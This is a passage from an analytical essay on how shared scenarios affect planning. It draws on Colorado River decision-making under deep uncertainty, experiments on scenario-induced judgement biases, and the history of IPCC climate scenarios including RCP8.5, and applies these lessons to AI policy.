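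Later work with the same model compared staged plans with fixed ones. Continuing current management had the highest regret in dry futures, and carrying out every measure at once had the highest regret in wet ones. Staged plans were more balanced, but they still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest, because past flows are an imperfect guide to future ones. The analysis also produced a break-even probability, as in the example. If the chance of a severe decline in flow was around 30%, the measures studied would probably not be enough, and the region would need more radical ones such as new pricing and water markets.

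The Bureau of Reclamation has since used the same family of methods to compare rules for running the reservoirs after 2026. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026) describes how each option was tested in 1,200 futures. (DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty.) One finding is that under the "Supply Driven" option, Lake Powell, the reservoir upstream of Lake Mead, is likely to fall below 3,500 feet if the river has a ten-year drought averaging less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The river averaged 11.8 million from 2012 to 2021. A water manager can act on this finding without knowing the probability of another such drought, because a drought that dry has happened recently.

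The method takes a lot of work. The Bureau ran six training webinars, built a website where users could design and test their own rules, and held three to six meetings with specialists for each resource it assessed. By November 2025 the site had 791 registered users. A standards body with six staff could not do this alone. It would also need a model that predicts consequences from assumptions about AI, and AI planners have no model as well tested as those used for reservoirs.

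### An ensemble is not a sample

A policy that succeeds in 80% of the futures tested in such an exercise does not necessarily have an 80% chance of success. That would follow only if the futures were a random sample of everything that could happen, with likelier futures appearing more often, and analysts do not choose them that way.

The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains how the agency chose 400 sequences of river flow, which it combined with three starting reservoir levels. It took 200 sequences from three existing collections, then added 50 based on a drought in the sixteenth century and 150 from a collection of 5,600, after removing 996 that it considered implausibly wet. An algorithm picked the additions to be as different as possible from the sequences already in the set and from each other. This is a good way to test a policy widely because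 it fills gaps in the set, and it also gives rare kinds of future as much space in the set as common ones.

The spread of the set is therefore not a probability range. Average flows in the 400 sequences run from about 8 million to 20 million acre-feet a year. For every drought length the Bureau examined, from two to twenty years, at least half of the sequences contain a worse drought than any since 1906. This does not mean that a record drought by 2060 has at least a 50% chance. The Bureau warns that risk percentages can change a great deal with the choice of sequences, and it uses the success rates only to rank the options, not as likelihoods of success. Schneider's warning about climate scenarios applies here too, because readers who are given no probabilities can easily mistake a count of futures for a probability.

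Rankings also depend on who chose the scenarios. Suppose the AI set contains four variants of continued progress, one slow-progress scenario and one take-off scenario, and each policy scores the same in all four variants. With equal weights, the continued-progress plan now averages 6.8 and the staged plan 6.3, so the winner has changed although nobody has learned anything new about AI. Maximin and minimax regret ignore duplicates and still select the staged plan, but they are vulnerable to omissions. If the set leaves out take-off, the staged plan and the continued-progress plan tie under both rules.

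The comparison also depends on the pass mark. If success means a score of at least 4, the staged plan succeeds in all three of the original scenarios and the continued-progress plan succeeds in two. If the pass mark is 5, each plan succeeds in two.

Colorado River planners have had a version of this dispute. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reported criticism that the government's flow estimates leave out future scarcity caused by climate change, although about a tenth of the Bureau's sequences average below 11 million acre-feet a year. It is harder for an outsider to criticize a set of 400 sequences than a single forecast, because the critic has to explain which kinds of sequences are missing or too numerous rather than propose a different number.

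Findings about the conditions under which a policy fails depend less on which futures are included than success rates do. Adding fifty wet sequences would raise the share of futures in which Lake Powell stays above 3,500 feet, but it should barely change how severe a drought must be to push the lake below that level. Such findings still depend on the simulation being right and on somebody having varied the input that matters. Searching through futures with different hiring times and research speeds would not reveal the danger of a stolen AI model if the simulation left out theft.

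### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing on the future

Supporters of RDM also hope that it helps people with different expectations agree on a policy. *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support* (2020) tested this on a simple model of a lake and the people who depend on it. The study solved the problem separately for three worldviews, evaluated each group's preferred solutions by the other two groups' standards, and then looked for adaptive policies that all three could accept for their own reasons. For AI planners, this would mean that a lab expecting take-off and an agency expecting slow progress could both accept the staged plan without first agreeing on a reference scenario.

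Unlike the modeled inhabitants of the lake, the seven Colorado River states had real water to lose. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), published in July, reports that they failed to reach consensus on long-term rules after four years of talks. Myskow's *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* (2026) reports that the talks were deadlocked even in the river's worst water year on record. A shared set of futures can show every state that cuts are coming, but it does not settle which state should take them. AI labs could likewise fail to agree if they accept the same scenarios but each wants a rival to slow down first.

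In August the federal government set rules for 2027 and 2028 only, within a ten-year framework for deciding later ones (Interior Department, 2026). This resembles the staged plan in the example, except that one authority imposed it. The federal government could do so because it runs the dams. Labs and governments in different countries have no such common authority, so they would have to negotiate the stages and triggers themselves.

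## Experiments on how scenarios change people's judgement

Before planners can apply a decision rule, someone has to judge how likely each scenario is or how well each policy would do in it, and the scenarios can influence those judgements. Psychologists have found that people often think an event is more likely after reading or imagining a story about it, which is a risk if every organisation reads the same story. Scenario planners often recommend using several contrasting scenarios to counter this effect, and experiments testing that advice have had mixed results. Most of the participants were students, so officials might react differently.

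### Detail makes a story more convincing

The 2028 story has four steps, from the arrival of month-long agents to insurers refusing to cover hospitals against hacking. If the first step has a 60% chance, and each later step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 7.5% chance. The refusal alone must be at least as likely, since insurers could also refuse cover for other reasons. This is an example of the conjunction rule, under which two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone.

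People often break this rule when the extra event supplies a reason for the other one. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983), 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul estimated the chances of several events in 1983. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance of a complete suspension of diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which limits the influence of a few very high answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. The second group's average was more than three times as high, although the two events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone.

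Other questions produced smaller differences. The forecasters gave a 0.22% chance to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic price rise. Among 245 students, the average estimate was 2.2% for a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people naturally ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and their estimate of the probability that both happen moves towards that answer. Scenario writers add causes because a chain of events is hard to follow without them. Each added cause makes the story easier to believe, even though it also makes the story less likely to come true.

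Ambiguity in the word "probability" does not fully explain the error. Some psychologists object that the word has several everyday meanings, so participants may have been judging which story was more believable. But Tversky and Kahneman had also found the error with a bet that did not mention probability. Students could win $25 if the sequence they picked turned up during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could never turn up without the shorter one. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% picked the longer sequence, which contained a larger share of green.

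The wording of a question can still make a large difference. When students estimated percentages in a health survey, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack. When they estimated how many out of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made this mistake. The rate fell to 11% among students who first estimated the number of men over 55 as well. Readers of the 2028 story could likewise picture 100 possible futures and estimate how many include insurers refusing cover, then how many match the whole story. This may work less well than in a health survey, because nobody can count futures the way a researcher can count men.

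Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, so their figures do not show how often planners make such errors in ordinary work. The forecasters also had nothing to lose by answering carelessly about a very unlikely event. However, the Istanbul study was realistic in that nobody saw both versions of the question, just as a minister who reads a detailed AI scenario rarely has a plainer version to compare it with.

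### Planning as if a scenario were true

People who use a reference scenario assume for a while that it will happen and work out what they would do. In psychological experiments, similar exercises have raised people's confidence that an imagined event will happen. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter found in a 1982 study that people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested for a crime came to think that it could really happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

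Researchers disagree about why this happens. One explanation is that people who explain an event build causal links that lead to it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested a simpler explanation, that an event seems more likely once it is easier to picture. In one experiment with 97 undergraduates, run before the presidential election, students imagined Jimmy Carter winning. Koehler's review of such studies, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), proposes that treating a possibility as true for the length of a task is enough to raise confidence in it, because people then see the problem, look for information and weigh evidence in ways that favour it. If Koehler is right, labelling a scenario as not a prediction will not fully prevent planners who use it from becoming more confident that it will happen.

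The effect also appears among experts who advise on real decisions. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran workshops at three American transport agencies. The experts came from haulage and shipping firms, government, universities and community groups, and they knew that the agency would consider their advice. The researchers randomly assigned them to groups with a similar mix of organisations and gave each group one scenario. Each group read its scenario, watched a video about it, discussed what it would mean for the region, and rated how useful each proposed investment would be in that future.

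Before and after this session, each expert also judged whether the agency should make each investment over the next 30 years. At an ocean port, 288 of 404 judgements (71%) changed. When the group had found an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changed judgements became more favourable, compared with 47% across all investments. When the group had found it wasteful, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% across all investments. A few hours with one scenario therefore moved the experts' advice about the real world towards that scenario. Experts who had been certain beforehand changed only 19 of 52 judgements (37%).

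When groups in a workshop use different scenarios, some of these shifts in judgement cancel out. If the lab, the cybersecurity agency and the standards body all use the same 2028 story, their judgements will tend to shift in the same direction. Separately recording what each organisation really expects helps only if the organisations do it before they start work on the scenario.

Giving each organisation a different scenario from an ensemble can also leave them with inconsistent probabilities. Suppose the lab works only on the 2028 scenario, the agency on the theft scenario and the standards body on the scenario in which agents stall until 2035. If each comes to give its own scenario a 50% chance, the probabilities add up to 150%, although at most one of the scenarios can happen. Planners who want probabilities should therefore have the same people judge all the scenarios and check that the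 total does not exceed 100%.

### How much weight people give a shared signal

In Morris and Shin's model, planners rely on a shared scenario more than its accuracy justifies, because it also helps them guess what others will do. Cornand and Heinemann (2010), in *Measuring Agents’ Reaction to Private and Public Information in Games*, tested this with 288 people in Strasbourg, mainly students. In each round, a computer paired them at random and drew a secret number between 50 and 450. Each participant received a private hint and each pair received a shared one, both equally accurate and within 10 of the secret number. Participants earned more if their choice was close to the secret number and to their partner's choice, and Cornand and Heinemann varied r, the weight on matching the partner.

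The table compares the average weight people gave the shared hint in the main sessions with two predictions. The first is the model's equilibrium, in which everyone reasons without limit about everyone else's reasoning. The second is for two-step reasoners, who expect others to weight the hints only by accuracy, which here means equally, and choose their best response to that.

| Weight on matching (r) | Equilibrium | Two-step reasoning | Observed in the later rounds |
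|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 49% (all rounds) |
| ¼ | 57% | 56% | 52% |
| ½ | 67% | 63% | 56% |
| 1 | 100% | 75% | 77% |

People relied more on the shared hint when matching mattered more, as the model predicts, but much less than they would in equilibrium. Practice did not bring them closer to equilibrium when r was ¼ or ½. In the version published in 2013, Cornand and Heinemann conclude that participants underestimated how much the shared hint reveals about other people's beliefs.

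This makes the harmful case in the model less worrying. In the earlier example with r at ¾, the scenario with a typical error of 2.8 years raised the average squared error of plans from 1.00 to 1.33. Two-step reasoners would give that scenario 19% weight instead of 33%, and the average squared error would be 0.94. Cornand and Heinemann show that a more precise public signal always helps among such reasoners.

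In related experiments, however, people gave imprecise public information more weight than even the equilibrium would justify, and the model's harmful case arises only when the public signal is imprecise. The Strasbourg participants received bare numbers as hints and knew exactly how accurate they were. Readers of an AI scenario have to guess its accuracy, and a detailed story may persuade them more than it should.

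The same experiment measured how much a shared signal helps people coordinate. When only matching counted, a participant could earn up to 100 points a round. Six groups averaged 10 points with only private hints and 88 once they also had a shared hint. Practice cannot explain this gap, because even the best strategy with private hints alone would have earned about 33 points on average. Six other groups averaged 92 points with only a shared hint and 88 once they also had private hints, which was not a statistically significant drop. Government agencies would probably benefit less, because they need a shared hint less than pairs of anonymous students who cannot talk.

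### Whether several scenarios make people less sure

Reading about several futures might make people less confident in any one forecast. The business scholar Paul Schoemaker tested this in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993). *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996) tested it with a control group, and so did *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019). Phadnis and colleagues also measured confidence, after the experts in their workshop had heard about all the scenarios.

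| Study | Participants and task | Compared with | Effect on confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoemaker | MBA students, who gave ranges for figures such as profit margin or market share | No control group | Ranges became wider, so confidence fell |
| Kuhn and Sniezek | 186 psychology undergraduates, who made 50-year forecasts of figures such as Chicago's murder rate | Students who read no scenario | Confidence rose after one scenario or two |
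| Phadnis and colleagues | Experts at a port, who made 285 judgements about 15 investments | The same experts' earlier answers | Average stayed the same (0.811 before, 0.814 after) |
| Goodwin and colleagues | 68 business students, who forecast next week's sales of six phones and tablets | Students who read no scenario | No significant change, and nearly all remained overconfident |

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Schoemaker looked at the width of people's ranges, while Kuhn and Sniezek's main result concerns people's stated confidence. Someone who has just read two stories about Chicago can feel better informed about the murder rate and still give a wider range for it. Kuhn and Sniezek found that any scenario raised people's confidence, but that the number and type of scenarios affected their uncertainty. Another difference is that their participants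 answered unfamiliar questions, whereas Schoemaker's students chose issues they knew about.

In the port study, about 70% of the experts' judgements changed between a questionnaire a few days before the workshop and another at its end, but the gains and losses in confidence cancelled out in the average. An ensemble may therefore change what people think about particular policies without making them more cautious overall.

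The two studies with control groups deserve more weight, because a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the scenarios from that of spending more time on the question. A pair of opposing scenarios did not make people less confident in either study. This is evidence that publishing an ensemble does not by itself reduce overconfidence, at least among students who read short scenarios once. Writing scenarios may help more than reading them. Goodwin and colleagues report earlier research in which people who wrote their own scenarios became less overconfident.

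### When a best case and a worst case make forecasts worse

Goodwin and colleagues also tested whether the scenarios made forecasts more accurate. They created 20 weeks of sales figures for each product by adding random noise to a constant 125 units, so the best forecast for the next week was always 125. One group saw only the figures. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, worded mildly for one group and strongly for the other.

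The average error was 16.9 units without scenarios, 24.3 with the mild ones and 23.4 with the strong ones, so scenarios made the errors about 40% larger. A commercial forecasting program had an average error of 10.7. The students then divided a production capacity of 750 units among the six products. Those who had read no scenarios would have sold an average of 665 of a possible 696 units, compared with 628 and 643 in the other groups.

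The cause seems to have been selective attention, with students accepting whichever scenario agreed with the latest sales figure and ignoring the opposite one. People who forecast from a graph tend to give the latest point too much weight. In the less noisy series, for every unit by which the last week's sales exceeded the average, forecasts were about 1.1 units too high without scenarios and about 1.5 units too high with them. The students did not notice the harm, and rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in making forecasts.

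Scenarios were at a greater disadvantage in the experiment than they would be in real life. Sales were random, so the stories contained no information about the next week, and attention to them could only do harm. A careful AI scenario should contain some information, and AI planners have no constant average to rely on. But planners could still attend to scenarios selectively. After a surprisingly strong model release, readers of a fast scenario and a slow one might forget the slow one, then return to it after a few quiet months. Fixed triggers agreed in advance would protect a staged plan from such swings better than a fresh judgement every quarter.

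Reading one scenario can also change how people judge another. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, participants judged what a scenario implied, and some of them had also seen an opposite one. Those who had seen both made more extreme forecasts in the direction of the scenario they were judging, and they were more confident. This makes it harder to compare judgements between organisations. If the standards body studies only the theft story while the agency studies it beside the stalled story, the agency may predict worse damage from the same theft. For their results to be comparable, both should read the same scenarios, probably in the same order.

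Goodwin and colleagues suggest giving the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios to separate groups before anyone decides, or appointing people to argue for each one. They did not test either arrangement. The transport workshops did something similar to the first. Each group worked on one scenario in the morning and presented its conclusions to everyone in the afternoon.

### Whether several scenarios lead to better choices

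An official may need a good policy more than an accurate forecast. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) describes an experiment with 252 graduate management students. It found that scenario planning reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. It also found that scenario planning improved decision quality more than traditional strategic planning tools did, but according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their own decisions. Goodwin's students also thought that scenarios had helped them, but their decisions were worse. The result on framing is therefore stronger than the result on decision quality.

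Phadnis and colleagues studied investment choices in a workshop at a federal transport agency. Twenty-seven experts recommended how to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ports. For each kind, they chose among four strategies, ranging from committing to specific projects (the least flexible) to setting aside funds for later decisions (the most flexible).

| Strategy | Share of recommendations before the workshop | Share after |
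|---|---|---|
| Option 1, specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| Option 3 | 12% | 23% |
| Option 4, funds only (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

Decision theory would recommend this change if the earlier example, in which no single scenario favoured the staged plan, is a fair model. The shift was moderate, and half of the recommendations still favoured specific projects. Phadnis and colleagues suggest the experts may have thought American infrastructure was too run-down to delay investment.

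The workshop had no control group, because the agency wanted every expert's advice. Some of the shift may therefore have come from a day of discussion with colleagues. The questionnaire drew attention to how flexible each strategy was, and the afternoon session encouraged participants to look for investments that did well in most scenarios. The experts were also not accountable for the outcome of their advice. Nobody checked whether their opinions lasted, or whether the investments turned out well.

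Officials who are responsible for a decision may resist a scenario that experts in a workshop would accept. In 2005 the new director of NASA's Johnson Space Center asked for a 20-year strategy. A team picked from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that took account of growing commercial and international activity in space. Many leaders thought commercial human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote alternatives closer to their existing assumptions. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises this history from a study led by someone with more than three decades inside NASA. The leaders' reaction resembles that of the transport experts, who seldom changed their minds if they had been certain beforehand.

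The scenarios may still have had an effect at NASA. During and after the retreat, people began to discuss one of the rejected ideas, that the centre should connect NASA with commercial and international partners. The centre later formed alliances, began working with industry and created the post of chief technologist. A single case cannot show that the scenarios caused these changes, since commercial spaceflight was growing anyway. Chermack, Phadnis, Schoemaker and their colleagues call scenario planning's advantages proven, but they also want better ways to measure its effects on thinking. The NASA case suggests that such measurements should continue for years, because a questionnaire on the day of the retreat would have recorded only the rejection.

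## Climate scenarios: four generations of a shared set

Climate researchers have used shared scenarios for more than thirty years, long enough to reveal effects that a one-day workshop cannot. They chose a set of scenarios rather than a single reference scenario, and since 2000 they have replaced the set every six to eleven years. Sharing a set made results from separate research groups comparable. However, thousands of studies relied on its most extreme scenario, which many people came to see as the future to expect if nobody acted on climate change.

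### How separate groups use one scenario

Several research groups work in sequence to produce and use climate projections. The first starts with a story about society, such as a world of rival blocs that trade little with each other. It turns the story into figures for population, income and technology, and enters them into an integrated assessment model, a computer model that links the economy with energy use, land use and greenhouse gas emissions. The output is an emissions scenario. Climate scientists enter the emissions into their own models to project temperature and rainfall, and other researchers use those projections to study floods, harvests or disease.

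The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) coordinates dozens of climate modelling centres, which run the same scenarios in rounds timed to suit the IPCC's reports. The highest-emissions scenario in the seventh round, CMIP7, began as a story of regional rivalry in which governments abandon climate policy. An integrated assessment model turned this story into emissions of 55 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide (CO2) a year by 2100. Hausfather (*The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, 2026) ran the emissions through 841 versions of a simple climate model. The median warming by 2100 was 3.3°C above 1850–1900 levels, and 90% of the versions gave between 2.6°C and 4.4°C.

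When climate centres share emissions scenarios instead of each writing its own, researchers can see where differences between their results come from. If two centres start from the same emissions and project different warming, the difference comes mostly from their climate models, and if one model gives different warming for two scenarios, it comes from the emissions. In Hausfather's runs, the "Medium" scenario had a median of 2.9°C and a range of 2.2°C to 3.9°C. That range is about four times as wide as the gap between the scenario's median and that of the highest scenario.

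*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of the newest set. It explains that the computing needed to run the models and the space needed to store their output strictly limit the number of scenarios. The table shows the four sets since 2000, with warming figures from Hausfather, who ran the highest scenario from each set through the same simple model.

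| Set | Published | Contents | Warming by 2100 in the highest scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRES | 2000 | 40 scenarios without climate policy, six of them chosen as markers | 4.6°C |
| RCPs | 2011 | Four pathways chosen from existing research | 4.9°C |
| SSPs | 2017 | Five stories about society, combined with different amounts of warming | 4.6–4.7°C |
| CMIP7 scenarios | 2026 | Seven emissions pathways | 3.3°C |

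### From SRES to the SSPs

At first the IPCC produced scenarios itself. According to *Scenarios* (2022), a history of the IPCC's scenario work, the IPCC published four in 1990 and six more, known as IS92, in 1992. Its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES) followed in 2000. Fifty authors wrote four storylines, which differed in whether the world became more global or more regional and whether it put the economy or the environment first. Six modelling teams turned the storylines into 40 scenarios.

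The next set, the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), was a stopgap. Climate modellers needed new inputs by 2010 for an IPCC report due in 2013, and writing new storylines would have taken too long. One group of researchers therefore developed the storylines while another picked four pathways from the existing literature for modellers to use in the meantime. Each pathway is named for its radiative forcing in 2100, the extra energy that greenhouse gases and other influences trap, in watts per square metre. The lowest is RCP2.6 and the highest is RCP8.5.

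The split saved time, but the four RCPs came from four different models with different assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. The difference between the results of RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 therefore does not show the effect of climate policy alone. The researchers who planned the RCPs warned in 2010 that RCP8.5 could not serve as the no-policy reference for the others.

The new storylines, called Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), appeared in 2017, about five years later than planned. The five storylines are sustainability, middle of the road, regional rivalry, inequality and fossil-fuelled development. Researchers place them along one side of a grid and seven levels of radiative forcing along the other. A researcher can hold the warming constant and ask how many more people would go hungry in a divided world than in a cooperative one. CMIP chose eight cells of this grid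 for the climate models, including SSP5-8.5, which combined the fossil-fuelled storyline with the same forcing as RCP8.5.

### Why the scenarios came without probabilities

SRES considered choosing one scenario as the likely one, but concluded that a single "best guess" was "neither desirable nor possible". Pielke and Ritchie add that the report emphasised four scenarios so that users would not mistake a middle one for the most likely.

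Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, two of the SRES authors, opposed Schneider's request for probabilities. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated experiments and measured frequencies, and that this idea does not carry over to the development of societies. Some environmental groups disliked the omission of probabilities, but for a different reason than Schneider did. Emissions fell modestly in some SRES scenarios even though none included climate policy, and without likelihoods these scenarios seemed to suggest that the problem might shrink by itself.

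Two later estimates show how widely probabilities for a scenario can differ. *The high-emissions 'RCP8.5' global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) reports a survey in which energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among possible futures without climate policy. It also reports a study, co-written by the economist William Nordhaus, that put the chance of exceeding RCP8.5 by the end of the century at 35%. The two questions were not identical, but a coastal city would plan very differently for a 5% chance than for a 35% chance.

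A 2023 workshop of 94 experts in Bangkok took a middle position. Its report, IPCC (2023), which the IPCC did not formally endorse, calls the likelihood of an individual scenario "impossible to define" but says researchers can estimate a bounded range. Emissions are almost certain not to follow any one exact path over 75 years, but it makes sense to ask whether they will stay between two limits.

The CMIP7 designers also gave the scenarios no probabilities, because the methods for estimating them rest on subjective judgements that many researchers do not share. But they required every scenario to be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible. They asked for the highest and lowest scenarios to be as extreme as plausibility allows, and they expect people to consider these two less likely than the ones in between.

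Planners can tell from this which scenarios are the outliers, but not how unlikely they are. That is enough for a planner who only wants to test a sea wall against a bad case. It would not have helped the government in the earlier testing-centre example, because that government had to know whether the probability of take-off was above or below about 17%.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

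In the 1990s, the IPCC recommended the full range of IS92 scenarios, but researchers often took a single one, IS92a, as their baseline. They later did the same with RCP8.5, with much larger consequences.

The design of the RCPs encouraged this. RCP8.5 was the only one of the four produced without any climate policy, so a climate scientist who wanted to show a world without such policy had no other obvious choice. Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who developed RCP8.5, called it "a high-emission business as usual scenario" in their 2011 paper. They meant that it was at the high end of many business-as-usual scenarios, and Riahi later told the climate news site Carbon Brief that the paper should have been clearer. Pielke and Ritchie blame the IPCC as well, for labelling RCP8.5 the set's one business-as-usual case.

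RCP8.5 was close to the top of the range. More than 90% of the other no-policy scenarios in the literature had lower emissions. This is a count of published scenarios rather than a probability, but the conjunction rule also suggests that RCP8.5 was unlikely. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the work on both the RCPs and the CMIP7 scenarios, told Carbon Brief that emissions can get that high only through a combination of factors, such as fast population growth together with heavy use of coal. Many more combinations lead to a forcing of 6 to 7 W/m².

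Pielke and Ritchie searched Google Scholar for papers from the beginning of 2020 to mid-June 2021 and found more than 8,500 that used the highest baselines, about 16 a day. Almost 7,200 used RCP8.5 and nearly 1,500 SSP5-8.5. These totals do not measure how many of the papers presented the scenarios as the expected future. Hausfather wrote in 2019 that hundreds of papers had called RCP8.5 "business as usual" after the IPCC's 2013 report.

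Many of the other papers had good reasons to use it. Warming stands out more clearly from natural variation when emissions are very high, so a physicist can study how the climate responds more easily, even if the scenario is unlikely. But a city deciding how much to spend on a sea wall needs some idea of the likelihood. Both used the same climate model runs, and the label "business as usual" misled the city about how likely the scenario was.

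### Criticism and defence

Pielke and Ritchie object mainly to the scenarios' assumptions about coal. In RCP8.5, coal consumption per person grows sixfold by 2100, and in SSP5-8.5 coal becomes the main fuel for the world's cars. The International Energy Agency and other forecasters, however, expected coal use to peak soon or thought it already had. Pielke and Ritchie compare the continued use of such scenarios to the way cancer researchers kept publishing on a misidentified cell line, and call it one of this century's most significant failures of scientific integrity.

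They also describe effects outside research. The US government drew on the IPCC scenarios to estimate the harm done by each tonne of CO2, and used that estimate in judging regulations. Consultancies and start-ups sold climate risk products that relied on RCP8.5. Press releases and news reports often dropped the technical qualifications, so readers learned of extreme results without learning what the researchers had assumed.

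Hausfather and the climate researcher Glen Peters made a narrower criticism in *Nature* in 2020. They asked researchers to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper. They did not accuse the field of misconduct. In his 2019 article, Hausfather had attributed the problem to poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenario and the climate scientists who used it.

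The climate scientist Christopher Field and the geophysicist Marcia McNutt were among those who defended the research community against Pielke and Ritchie. One argument for the high scenario is that it looked reasonable when it appeared, because global CO2 emissions had risen by 30% in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50% (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather 2026, in *Factcheck*). Emissions roughly followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s and have been closer to RCP4.5 since.

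Another argument is that the climate could reach the state described in RCP8.5 with lower emissions. Climate models in the RCP experiments all used prescribed CO2 concentrations. When researchers instead gave the models RCP8.5's emissions and had them calculate the concentration, it was 44 parts per million higher on average, because warming weakens the natural processes that absorb CO2. The forcing was about 8.75 instead of 8.5. Van Vuuren also argued that researchers need a high-end scenario to explore what could happen, provided that they label it as one.

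These are good reasons to keep a stress scenario but not to call it business as usual, a description van Vuuren called incorrect. The two sides largely agree about the label but disagree about whether RCP8.5 was ever plausible and whether its misuse was a failure of integrity or of communication.

### The 2026 revision

Van Vuuren and colleagues published the design of the CMIP7 scenarios in April 2026, after three years of meetings and several rounds of review, and the emissions data followed on 1 September. They judged that the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emissions trends had made the emissions in SSP5-8.5 implausible. In Hausfather's simple climate model, the top of the range for warming in 2100 fell from 4.7°C to 3.3°C. The new highest scenario has total CO2 emissions of about 3,820 billion tonnes between 2024 and 2100, half as much as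 SSP5-8.5.

| Scenario | What happens to emissions | CO2 emitted, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Median warming in 2100 (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | 3,820 | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | As High until mid-century, then net zero CO2 by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8°C (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9°C (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | As Medium until 2040, then net zero CO2 by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3°C (1.7–3.3) |
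| Low | Warming is likely to stay below 2°C | 673 | 1.8°C (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | Later cuts, then large-scale removal of CO2 from the air | 384 | 1.7°C (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | Warming exceeds 1.5°C by as little as is plausible | 310 | 1.6°C (1.1–2.5) |

The bottom of the range rose slightly, because emissions did not fall after 2020 as the lowest SSP scenarios had assumed. In the Very Low scenario, warming now peaks at around 1.8°C before falling.

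The designers also dropped baselines that assume no climate policy. Many countries have had climate policies for years, and some of the effects, such as cheap solar panels, would remain if those policies ended. The Medium scenario is still a baseline in that it adds no new policy. It includes only measures that governments had officially adopted by 2025, not pledges without policies behind them.

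Van Vuuren and colleagues write that nobody should consider the Medium scenario the most likely, but a user who wants a single forecast will probably choose it, as earlier users chose RCP8.5. SRES deliberately offered no middle scenario, whereas the new set has one called Medium, which continues current policies. Its median warming also falls within the 2.5°C to 3°C that van Vuuren told Carbon Brief the world is on course for. The error would probably be smaller this time, since the designers did not build Medium as an extreme case, but users would still overlook the possibility that policy is rolled back or rapidly strengthened.

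Comparing the old highest scenario with the new Medium one, a difference of about 1.7°C, also exaggerates how much the outlook has improved. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) point out in *On the death of RCP8.5* that RCP8.5 was never the world's most likely path. The older no-policy scenarios averaged about 3.5°C of warming, and they put current policies at 2.8°C using preliminary data. They therefore credit policy and technology with a reduction of about 0.7°C. Mislabelling RCP8.5 as the most likely path made the danger look greater than it was, and now makes the progress look more than twice as large as it is.

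### The political reaction and the scenarios still in use

On 16 May 2026 President Trump wrote on social media that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" McSweeney and colleagues explain that the IPCC had made no such admission. The announcement Trump was referring to came from researchers working with CMIP, and the IPCC replied that it did not own the scenarios. Outsiders can easily miss this division of roles, because the IPCC commissioned SRES itself and, after handing the work over to researchers in 2006, kept sponsoring the meetings at which they planned the later sets.

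Trump's administration had already criticised RCP8.5 in a May 2025 executive order, objecting to federal agencies' use of the scenario and calling it misleading to present it as a likely outcome. The people who built RCP8.5 agreed that presenting it this way was misleading. The scenario's misuse had given opponents of climate policy a fair criticism, which some of them then extended to climate science as a whole. Hausfather and colleagues note the irony that Trump's policies, such as keeping coal plants open, resemble the world of the new High scenario.

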